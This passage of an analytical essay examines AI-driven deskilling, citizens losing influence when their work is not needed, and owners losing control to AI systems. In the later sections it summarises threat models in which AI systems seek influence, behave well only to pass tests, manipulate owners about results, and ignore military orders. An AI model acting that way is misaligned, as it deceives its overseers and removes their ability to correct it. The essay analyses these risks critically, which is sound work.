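When people lose skills, their dependence on machines becomes hard to reverse because finding a substitute takes longer. Suppose a profession has 30,000 members, evenly spread over 30-year careers, and stops training newcomers. After 20 years, 10,000 members remain. If each member can then train one newcomer every five years, the profession can regain its old size in less than 15 years. If training doesn't resume for another ten years, nobody is left to teach. Books, recordings and AI tutors would help, but learners would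 have no experienced person to tell them whether they had learned the job properly.

A profession can shrink like this even if no individual forgets anything. The fall in hiring of young Americans in exposed occupations would have this effect if it continued long enough.

### Doctors who had got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

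| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Doctor found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

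Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the centres had AI. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI could not make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

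*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published objections. One is that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. But that number fell by about a fifth, as the detection rate did, and missed significance only because it varies more. The stable figure for advanced adenomas is a better reason to doubt that doctors lost skill, or at least to think that they mostly missed less dangerous growths. Another colonoscopy study provides contrary evidence, and an editorial on it titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results a reassuring signal.

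### Programmers who learn with AI

In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

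The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs when supervising a machine that writes it. Margondai and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2014 study of pilots, in which cockpit automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If this pattern holds more widely, people will first lose the skills they would need to take over from a machine.

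Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the tasks finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and scored 39 per cent. Those who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86 per cent. But only 26 people used AI, split across six such groups, and they chose their own way of working, so the best learners may just have been the most curious.

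An experiment with students more closely resembles the case of the firm that cannot read its software. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, general snippets. The students built a small web game, answered questions about their own code, and then added new features without the agent. Those who had used the agent did better on the original game but understood their code much less. They were only slightly better at extending it, and that advantage came from starting with better code. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

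*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, suggests that both reading and writing code are becoming less relevant to them. If AI-written code is reliable, leaving this work to AI is a sensible way to save time. But a firm that does so for long enough may end up with software that no employee understands.

The effect also appears outside programming. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, and about half of the participants had AI help at first. Once the AI was gone, those who had used it solved 76 per cent of the remaining problems and skipped more than the others, who solved 89 per cent.

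*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that AI designed to discourage people from simply taking its answers may help preserve their learning, but that making them more skilled than people who never had AI remains an unsolved problem.

### What these studies cannot show about societies

The experiments lasted an hour or two, and the colonoscopy study covered about six months. None of them shows whether people catch up after a year, or what happens to someone who has used AI since school. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure whether people learn but are small, while records of AI use cover millions of people but do not show what they learn.

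Most people could lose a skill without harming society if enough specialists kept it, so even perfect data on individuals would not settle the question for a society. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers some support for this. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records suggest that AI replaced their practice generally improved more slowly, but the study found no such link among those who had qualified for elite competitions. One explanation is that contests which forbid AI select people who still practise. Examinations without AI could do the same for doctors or engineers.

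Past technologies also give reasons for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, while current AI can plan and write the whole answer. Margondai and colleagues reasonably leave open whether AI breaks with the earlier pattern. There is good evidence that people learn less from work that AI does for them, weaker evidence that experts lose what they already know, and almost none about whole professions.

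### Whether this is only specialisation

One could reply that specialisation has always meant dependence. A software engineer depends on farmers for food, and farmers depend on machines. Wiener noted in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that wheat farmers had long depended on the McCormick reaper. People gave up older skills because others could do the work better, and most are richer and safer as a result. By this argument, relying on AI for diagnosis is no stranger than relying on a doctor.

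A person can be unable to do most things and still live well. But specialisation among people has had safeguards that reliance on AGI might lack. A farmer needs things from the people he feeds, so neither side can easily dictate terms. If one farmer stops selling, people can buy from others. If a machine fails, somebody still knows how to do the work or build another.

Competition, mutual need, ownership and human skill can make dependence safer, but AGI would affect each differently. Several companies could still offer rival systems, although systems built in similar ways may share the same faults. Mutual need would largely disappear if machines could do everything that people do, including maintaining machines. People would still own the machines, but ownership helps only if they can enforce it. Human skill might disappear too, unless someone paid to preserve it. Specialisation has so far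 made individuals depend on other people, so it offers no example of humanity as a whole relying on work that no human being can do or check.

A country could preserve some human skill by paying one worker in 200 to keep practising essential jobs without AI. This would take up about half a per cent of its labour, and after AGI it would lose even less output. Complexity is a harder problem, because people who practised running today's electricity grid might be unable to run one that machines had redesigned several times. The country would also have to keep a simpler grid working, one that could supply water pumps and hospitals but not the whole economy. It could then switch the machines off and survive, though it would be much poorer for a while.

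## Whether people keep their influence when their work is not needed

Even if a country could survive switching off its machines, most of its citizens might have no say in the decision. People have influence when they can get a government or a firm to do something it would not otherwise do.

Work gives people influence because they can stop doing it. Suppose a rail strike would cost a country £500 million and meeting the strikers' demands would cost £300 million, so the government saves money by giving in. If machines can run four trains in five, the same strike would cost about £100 million, and the government would have little reason to settle.

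The argument that AGI would take this influence away from nearly everyone has four premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| States and firms have served ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service | Empirical, about history |
| AGI removes that need | True of work by definition, a forecast for armies and tax revenue |
| Institutions come to serve whatever sustains them | Empirical for oil states, conjecture for AI |
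| Votes, laws and property do not fully make up for the loss | Conjecture for whole countries, with a few precedents |

If all four are true, most people lose influence even if every machine obeys its owner, so making AI systems more obedient would not solve the problem.

### The intelligence curse

The best-known version compares AI to oil. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), argues that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government funded by taxes gains from good schools and honest courts because they make citizens more productive. Technology companies give engineers high salaries and free meals because rivals would otherwise hire them.

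Some governments need few citizens to produce their income. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if it lives largely on payments for a resource such as oil, and they speak of a resource curse because many such countries have stayed poor or badly governed. Drago and Laine attribute much of this to incentives, since building schools does not increase oil production. They expect a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to reason the same way. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would gain nothing by paying for schools.

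They would also take it as evidence that the curse had begun if a government relied on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway or Saudi Arabia relies on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. But Norway is among the best-governed countries in the world, so similar reliance on AI companies could easily be a false alarm.

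Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human officials and soldiers. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs too. They add that a country which taxed AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind countries that did not. Whether it did would depend on the size of the tax, and even in Tabarrok's most dramatic case, compensating workers takes only about 5 per cent of GDP, which is a modest disadvantage.

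### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as machines replace them. It argues that people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do so without intending to, because institutions depend on their work and spending. Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, for example, so firms mostly make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

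As AI takes over work, households have less to spend, and AI systems begin to choose suppliers and investments. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to faster rivals. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

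Governments would lose three ties to their citizens. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages gains much less from having a skilled and healthy population. Rulers who rely on human soldiers and police have to worry that they will refuse orders, as an elite KGB unit did in August 1991 when coup leaders wanted it to storm the Russian parliament. Armed drones that obeyed their commander would remove that worry, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. Finally, if AI drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need help from another AI system to use it.

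Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why a democratic state might not correct an economy that had stopped serving people. Firms that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A state that supports its citizens with payments also gains power over them, because they depend on it for income and no longer fund it. Companies and armies face the same pressure to automate at the same time, so none of them is likely to stay unaffected for long enough to restrain the others.

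These losses could feed one another without ending in collapse. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale, each point costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence lost costs them *b* more points of economic influence. As long as *a* × *b* is below one,

total economic loss = 10 / (1 − *a* × *b*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is about 13 points and the spiral soon stops. If both are 0.9, the total is about 53 points. If their product reaches one, the spiral continues until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think both numbers are above zero, but they do not estimate either, so their claim that the loss could become effectively irreversible is a conjecture.

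People might also give up influence gradually, through their conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies users whose beliefs, values or actions come to reflect the AI's output more than their own judgement, and distinguishes this from the structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The two kinds of loss could combine at work. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, and the people in those teams mostly went along with the AI, important decisions would stop reflecting human values well before AI did the whole job.

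### What governments gave in return for taxes and soldiers

History supports the claim that rulers shared power partly because they needed people. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states became more responsive as they bargained with their subjects for money and soldiers. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Jonathan Weigel, 2020) tests whether taxation makes people demand a say in government. In the experiment, the government of a large Congolese city sent property-tax collectors to a random selection of its 356 neighbourhoods. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town-hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. This is strong evidence that taxation increases political participation, though it does not show that officials responded to what residents said.

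Military service also helped extend the vote. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men who had served in the war from the age of 19, while it took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), find that railways made huge armies practical in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The age of the mass army therefore overlapped with the spread of the vote.

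But people have gained and kept the vote without being needed as soldiers. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and when the United States ended the draft in 1973, no young man lost his vote as a result. The end of conscription is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a state stops needing something from its citizens. The result is mildly reassuring, but the test is only partial because the state still needed their work and taxes.

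A third explanation, which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put forward in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), is that European elites gave poorer people the vote to prevent revolution. Promising higher wages or benefits would not have been enough, because the elite could withdraw them once the unrest had passed. The vote made the promise credible by giving poorer people a lasting say over taxes and spending. Aidt and Jensen's study of Europe from 1820 to 1938 supports this, finding that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary unrest in other countries. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer an explanation that does not depend on a threat. They argue that much of the British elite gained from a wider franchise because it pushed politicians to spend on public goods such as clean water instead of favours for a few.

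*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) concludes that AGI would weaken elites' support for democracy, because strikes would no longer stop production and machines could suppress unrest. This follows if elites shared power mainly out of fear. If Lizzeri and Persico are closer to the truth, some wealthy people would still have reasons to want elections.

People have often had no influence even when their work was needed. American cotton planters depended on the labour of enslaved people, and used violence to make sure they could not withhold it. After the Black Death made labour scarce in fourteenth-century Europe, English landowners passed a law to hold wages down, with limited success. Over the following centuries, landowners in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. Work gives people influence only if they are free to refuse it, so the first premise needs the word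 "partly".

### Which needs would go first

By definition, AGI would end employers' need for human work. But governments would still need human soldiers until robots could fight and stand guard, and taxes on pay until they found another source of revenue. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell puts taxes on employment at 67 per cent of American government revenue in 2024 and 46 per cent of British revenue. Replacing that much revenue would probably take years of new legislation, during which politicians would still have to win elections.

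People can also use their influence while they still have it. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scripts, and American dockworkers later secured protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups bargained while their employers still needed them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. If the argument about influence is right, a union or an electorate could win a protection this year that it may be unable to win once machines can do its members' work.

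### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the main evidence that institutions come to serve whatever sustains them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

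Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo concluded instead, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), that countries did not tend to become less democratic as they relied more on natural resources. Comparing countries with one another can mislead, because a country may have been a dictatorship long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in many cases from before they relied on resources. Some of their results suggested a slight benefit to democracy.

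Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the long periods hid a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. Andersen and Ross find that oil did hold back democracy from about that time. This seems the best reading of the evidence, although it rests on only a few decades and on a group of countries, many of them in the Middle East.

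If they are right, who receives the money from AI matters a great deal. Oil seems to have harmed democracy when it made rulers rich without their subjects' consent. A government that had to collect its share from private AI companies would be weaker than a king who owns oil wells. Compared with the king's subjects, its citizens might have less to fear from their ruler but more to fear from the companies.

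Living conditions can also differ greatly between countries with similar oil wealth. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes* is therefore wrong to say that most people in countries such as Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog argue that most Gulf monarchies are generous because their rulers fear revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler with AI surveillance and drones would have less to fear. Oman also shows that people can become better off without gaining influence, since Omanis gained health care but not the power to remove their sultan.

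Other Gulf states, such as Qatar, separate work from benefits even more sharply. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do almost all the private-sector work and have almost no political rights. Citizens, whose work private firms hardly need, receive well-paid public jobs and generous services. A state can evidently support people because they are citizens, even when others do the work. But Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens, and its rulers are free to decide how much to give them.

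Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its citizens still control their government. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for more than 60 years when it found oil in 1969. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. On that evidence, established democracies should withstand large AI revenues better than dictatorships would.

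Norway is still a weak test of what AGI would do. Drago and Laine list it among the countries that get most of their earnings from resources, but by their own figure about 70 per cent of the government's revenue comes from elsewhere. The Norwegian state needs its people's work and taxes, and it conscripts both men and women. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large unearned income while it still needs its citizens in other ways. A commenter on *the intelligence curse an essay series* also objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many respects for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. That is a fair criticism of the two-country comparison, but it applies less to studies that cover many countries.

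*The Intelligence Curse* also supports the general principle with older history. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power then spread and inequality fell. Such examples make it plausible that technology shapes institutions over centuries, but they do not show how fast this happens. If an incentive took 200 years to overcome habit and law, people would have plenty of time to respond.

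### Pensioners, votes and the law

Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that influence depends on work. They do little paid work and armies do not recruit them, yet politicians compete to please them. Britain's "triple lock" generally raises the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. According to the Census Bureau, 76 per cent of American citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51 per cent of those aged 18 to 24.

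Public payments may have created some of this influence. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell found that older Americans became more active in politics as Social Security grew, because it gave them the means to take part and a reason to defend their benefits. A basic income might have the same effect on almost the whole electorate. Zvi Mowshowitz largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that paying taxes matters much for political representation. He mentions Mitt Romney's 2012 remark that 47 per cent of Americans paid no income tax. Every adult citizen among them could vote on the same terms as those who paid.

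Pensioners, however, live among people who work. Most workers expect to grow old, and many have parents they would otherwise have to support. People also tend to think pensioners have earned their pensions. A government that cancelled pensions would therefore anger the people whose work it needs.

If nearly everybody lived on public payments, they would have even more votes than pensioners have now, and an honest election would protect them well. The difficulty would be keeping elections honest. Today a president who wants to ignore a result needs officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and risks strikes and unpaid taxes. AGI could remove all of these obstacles. Pensioners show that people who do not work can still influence governments by voting, but every country where they vote still needs other people to work.

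Some protection would remain. Rival politicians and wealthy families also benefit from elections, which let them replace one another without violence. Courts could rule against a government, and other governments might punish it. In an earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago concedes that voters in healthy democracies could beat the curse. He and Laine think escaping it probably requires democracy, which would leave a dictatorship with AGI no comparable way out.

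Laws and property have failed to protect people before, when those people had no votes and the government did not need their work. Carvalho considers the destruction of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for what AGI might do. The Cherokee, for example, had land, treaties and, from 1832, a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Settlers wanted their land rather than their labour, and in 1838 the American army drove most of them out. Citizens of a modern democracy are much better placed, because they can vote and their fellow citizens regard them as equals, but their legal rights also protect them only if somebody is willing to enforce those rights.

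### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to notice the loss and still fail to stop it, because every firm and country that held back would fall behind. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers this too mechanical. He points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes the feedback that worsens the loss but omits the feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and changes in public opinion of AI. In the formula above, such reactions would lower *a* and *b*, perhaps enough to stop the spiral. He expects open conflict, possibly well before AGI, since people react to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened.

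Jedlička's criticism gives a convincing reason to doubt that people would lose their influence smoothly, but it does not show that they would come out ahead. Societies have seldom accepted large losses quietly, and the strikes over automation show that resistance has already begun. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Dorrell quotes, also expects "a massive fight" over automation and does not predict who would win. But resistance has to succeed while workers can still stop the trains, before machines replace them and leave them able only to march.

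Cowen's own objections to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, are more basic. He asks when humans were ever in control. He also observes that any individual is already almost powerless against everyone else combined, yet others rarely gang up on her. He expects checks and balances to last because AI systems in America and China are unlikely to conspire with each other.

Mowshowitz replies that the argument never assumed a conspiracy. Competition is enough, because each company hands decisions to AI for its own reasons and nobody chooses the overall result. He accepts that no single group has been in control, but says that human preferences steered events as long as every powerful institution needed people's cooperation. This answers the point about conspiracy, but Cowen's point about the lone individual is harder to dismiss, because the law does protect many people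 who could not protect themselves. However, it does so in societies where most people want the same protection and officials need their support.

Drago and Laine argue that abundance would reduce the harm but would not make power unimportant, since rich countries and rich people still compete. They hope that AI will help people coordinate, but doubt that it will do so before it replaces human work. The commenter who disliked the comparison with Norway also finds it implausible that AI progress would stop just when machines could do every job and were still harmless. Drago and Laine forecast gradual progress, slowed by robotics. If AI instead advanced much faster, society might face other dangers before its institutions had time to adjust to the new incentives.

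### If a few people own the machines

The argument is strongest if a handful of companies own most of the machines. In Carvalho's scenario, governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies buy up energy suppliers and chip makers, and they raise their prices once customers have dismissed their staff and cannot go back. They could also cut off a firm or a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The power to stop production would then have passed from workers to the companies.

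Concentration would also change whom a finance minister has to please. British taxes on employment come from tens of millions of workers, and no single worker can damage the budget by leaving. If five companies paid that 46 per cent of revenue instead, each would supply about 9 per cent of revenue, and the government would take very seriously a threat from any of them to move abroad. Dorrell warns that a government which funds its citizens from such companies might become more responsive to the companies than to the public.

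A government could seize the data centres on its territory, as oil states seized wells, so their owners would not necessarily have final control. After a seizure, power would pass to whoever controlled the state. Carvalho thinks governments and AI companies are likely to merge to some degree for security reasons. In either case, most citizens would have little influence unless they could still vote out the people in charge.

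He also considers a future in which AI is cheap enough for anybody to run. No company could then threaten to withhold it, and each country could have its own systems. Profits might still concentrate in a few large platforms, as they did on the internet, where Google and Amazon earned more than the equipment suppliers, but he expects the concentration to be milder. He argues that elites would no longer need ordinary people's work, however many AI companies there were.

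That last claim is much weaker, though not refuted, if most people own a substantial share of the machines, because the income no longer goes first to an elite that can decide whether to pass it on. Cheap software would not be enough, since people also need chips, land and electricity to earn anything with it. Voting shares that people could not easily sell would give citizens more say than a public fund, which would spread the income but leave the decisions with the government. If ownership is narrow, people's influence depends almost entirely on elections.

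Losing influence is also less serious if people can win it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore the influence they have lost. The American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, after the company had dominated the country's oil refining for decades. It could do so because Standard Oil did not run the courts or the police. A government could likewise break up an AI company, as long as its courts and police did not depend on that company's systems.

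## Whether control could pass from human owners to AI systems

A government that broke up an AI company would gain little if nobody could direct the company's machines afterwards. Owning a machine gives someone a legal claim to it and to what it earns, but does not guarantee control of it. A hired driver, for example, controls a lorry that belongs to somebody else.

Suppose a landowner lives abroad while a steward runs his estate and sends him £100,000 a year. The landowner has never farmed, cannot make sense of the accounts and knows nobody else who could do the job. If he dismissed the steward, he would lose about £300,000 in poor harvests while a successor learned the work. Even if he discovers that the steward is cheating him, and an honest successor would stay for ten years, he does better to keep the steward as long as the steward takes less each year than

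cost of replacing him / years the successor would stay = £300,000 / 10 = £30,000,

ignoring interest. If he cannot tell what the estate could earn, he may lose much more without noticing. And if dismissing the steward would ruin the estate for good, the landowner has no threat left, and his deeds entitle him only to whatever the steward chooses to send.

Large companies already separate ownership from control. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described how shareholders had become too numerous and scattered to direct the managers. Shareholders have still mostly done well, because auditors, courts, takeovers and rival managers limit what a manager can get away with. But those protections depend on people who understand the business well enough to judge the manager, and AGI might leave nobody with that understanding.

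Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hands work to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. Companies now sell AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics of this problem and the law of agency to them.

### How owners could lose control without a revolt

According to one argument, AI systems could end up in control if firms let them make most decisions about production because they decide faster and better than people. Owners would come to depend on the systems because they could no longer judge those decisions and could not replace the systems without heavy losses. If the systems' aims differed from the owners' aims, or if competition favoured firms that pursue growth above everything else, the owners would keep their shares while the systems did something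 the owners would not have chosen.

Control passing to AI systems is a different worry from a few rich people owning all the machines, because the rich would lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues treat it as part of gradual disempowerment, and add that AI work may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

The argument depends on AI systems being hard to replace and having different aims from their owners. An owner who could quickly switch to another system would have little to fear from a bad one, and being unable to switch would do no harm if the system's aims were exactly the owner's.

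One reason to expect different aims is that nobody can write complete instructions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training an AI model to drafting an employment contract. No employer can foresee every situation, so workers normally fill the gaps in the contract with their own judgement and sense of decency. An AI developer also cannot specify the right behaviour for every case, and it is hard to predict what the model will do in the remaining cases.

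Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, tries to measure how far power has moved. His index is

power shift = (income of AGI labour + income of AGI-owned capital) / total income,

so it runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest version of his model, the index depends only on fixed exponents in the production formula, and adding more AGI does not change it. A larger problem is that he counts income earned by machines as power held by machines. Under present law that income goes to the machines' owners. The index could stand at 0.9 while people firmly controlled every machine, or at 0.1 while AI systems ran the banks and the power grid and nobody could overrule them.

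### Getting what one measures

The best-known account of such a loss of control is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI would probably not go wrong through a sudden attack by a malicious machine. He starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A company can test a thousand advertisements and keep the one that sells most, but no quick test shows whether the product improved its buyers' lives. Machine learning makes the pursuit of measurable goals far more powerful, so the gap between what people measure and what they want matters more.

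Suppose a city rates its automated police force by the number of complaints it receives. The force can reduce complaints by catching burglars or, more quickly, by making complaints harder to file. Christiano expects something similar to happen to investors. In his account, they will own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but advisers will manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. He distinguishes "increasing my wealth on paper" from increasing "my effective control over resources".

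At first, people would notice such failures and choose better measures. As the economy became more complicated, choosing a good measure would become too hard for people, so they would give that job to AI systems trained on another measure. For a while, most people would really be getting richer, so well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

Christiano's second concern is that training might produce systems that seek influence. Developers try out huge numbers of behaviours and keep those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because scoring well would get it used. He does not know how often this would happen. Influence would be useful for many different goals, which suggests that it could be common. But developers change systems gradually, and a system might settle into honest behaviour before it was capable of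 faking it. Testing for good behaviour helps only if the tests can detect systems that behave well just to pass them.

Such systems would behave well as long as misbehaving would reduce their influence. That could change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a rapid collapse. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which a military commander gives an order, the automated forces ignore it, and the attempt to regain control runs into the same problem. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he compares this to delegating the world's work to 100 billion employees. People would have nobody else to turn to, and the employees could stop them from reversing the decision.

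The part of the argument about bad measures is easier to believe, because the problem already exists. Hospitals and schools that have to meet targets sometimes improve the figures and little else. But people often find out. A burglary victim, for example, knows about the burglary whatever the crime statistics show. Owners would therefore be most exposed to misleading measures where they never see the results themselves, as with a charity that works abroad.

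### The production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a hypothetical failure for which no single system is to blame. Companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software proves able to do nearly all of the managers' work, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, property and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, until together they need nothing from outside to keep running. Critch calls this network the production web.

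People receive cheap goods and generous retirement packages. Board members find it harder and harder to tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts don't help, because American competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and prices are very low. In one version, governments could stop the companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need.

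Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which engineers are automated before managers and one in which banks adapt instead of falling behind, and the result is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. He concludes that correcting the aims of one AI system or closing one company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure on all the systems and companies.

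However, the story does not explain why competition would favour disloyal AI systems. A company whose AI system faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and work just as fast. Companies that wait for people to approve each decision are at a disadvantage, but companies with loyal systems are not obviously so. Poisoning the air would also harm the shareholders, so the story's ending requires either disloyal systems in most companies or a failure to regulate pollution, which is a familiar problem. Competition itself would favour disloyal systems only if serving owners put a company at a disadvantage, which it might, for example, because owners want to spend some of the money.

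### Owners who spend and machines that reinvest

Suppose that all capital earns 15 per cent a year. People own half of it, spend 5 points of the return on living and reinvest the other 10. AI systems hold the other half and reinvest everything. After *t* years,

people's share of wealth = 1.10^*t* / (1.10^*t* + 1.15^*t*).

| Year | People's wealth (start = 1) | Wealth held by AI systems (start = 1) | People's share |
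|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 39% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 16.4 | 29% |
| 30 | 17.4 | 66.2 | 21% |
| 50 | 117 | 1,084 | 10% |

After 30 years, people are more than 17 times as rich as they were, but their share of all wealth has fallen from half to about a fifth, without anyone stealing or breaking a law.

The seventeenfold gain matters most for living standards, because people can buy far more of everything machines can make. Power depends more on people's share of total wealth, since most ways of getting power are contests. Someone who spends 17 times as much as before on supporting a candidate gains nothing if the other side's spending rises 66-fold. A group with half the votes in a company can block any decision, while a group with a fifth usually cannot. The share also matters for anything in fixed supply. If land prices rose in line with total wealth, they would be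 about 42 times as high after 30 years, and people could afford only 42 per cent as much land as at the start.

Absolute wealth still gives people some power because it can pay for independence from AI. People who were 17 times richer could easily afford to keep a simple power grid running without AI, as long as they started before they needed it.

The result depends heavily on the gap in spending. If people spent 1 point of their return, they would have 43 per cent of all wealth after 30 years. A yearly tax of 5 per cent on the wealth held by AI systems would keep the shares equal, if a government could collect it. The shares would also stay equal if the AI systems spent 5 points on aims of their own. Any AI system that spent part of its return on aims other than growth would therefore lose share to those that reinvested everything, just as people would.

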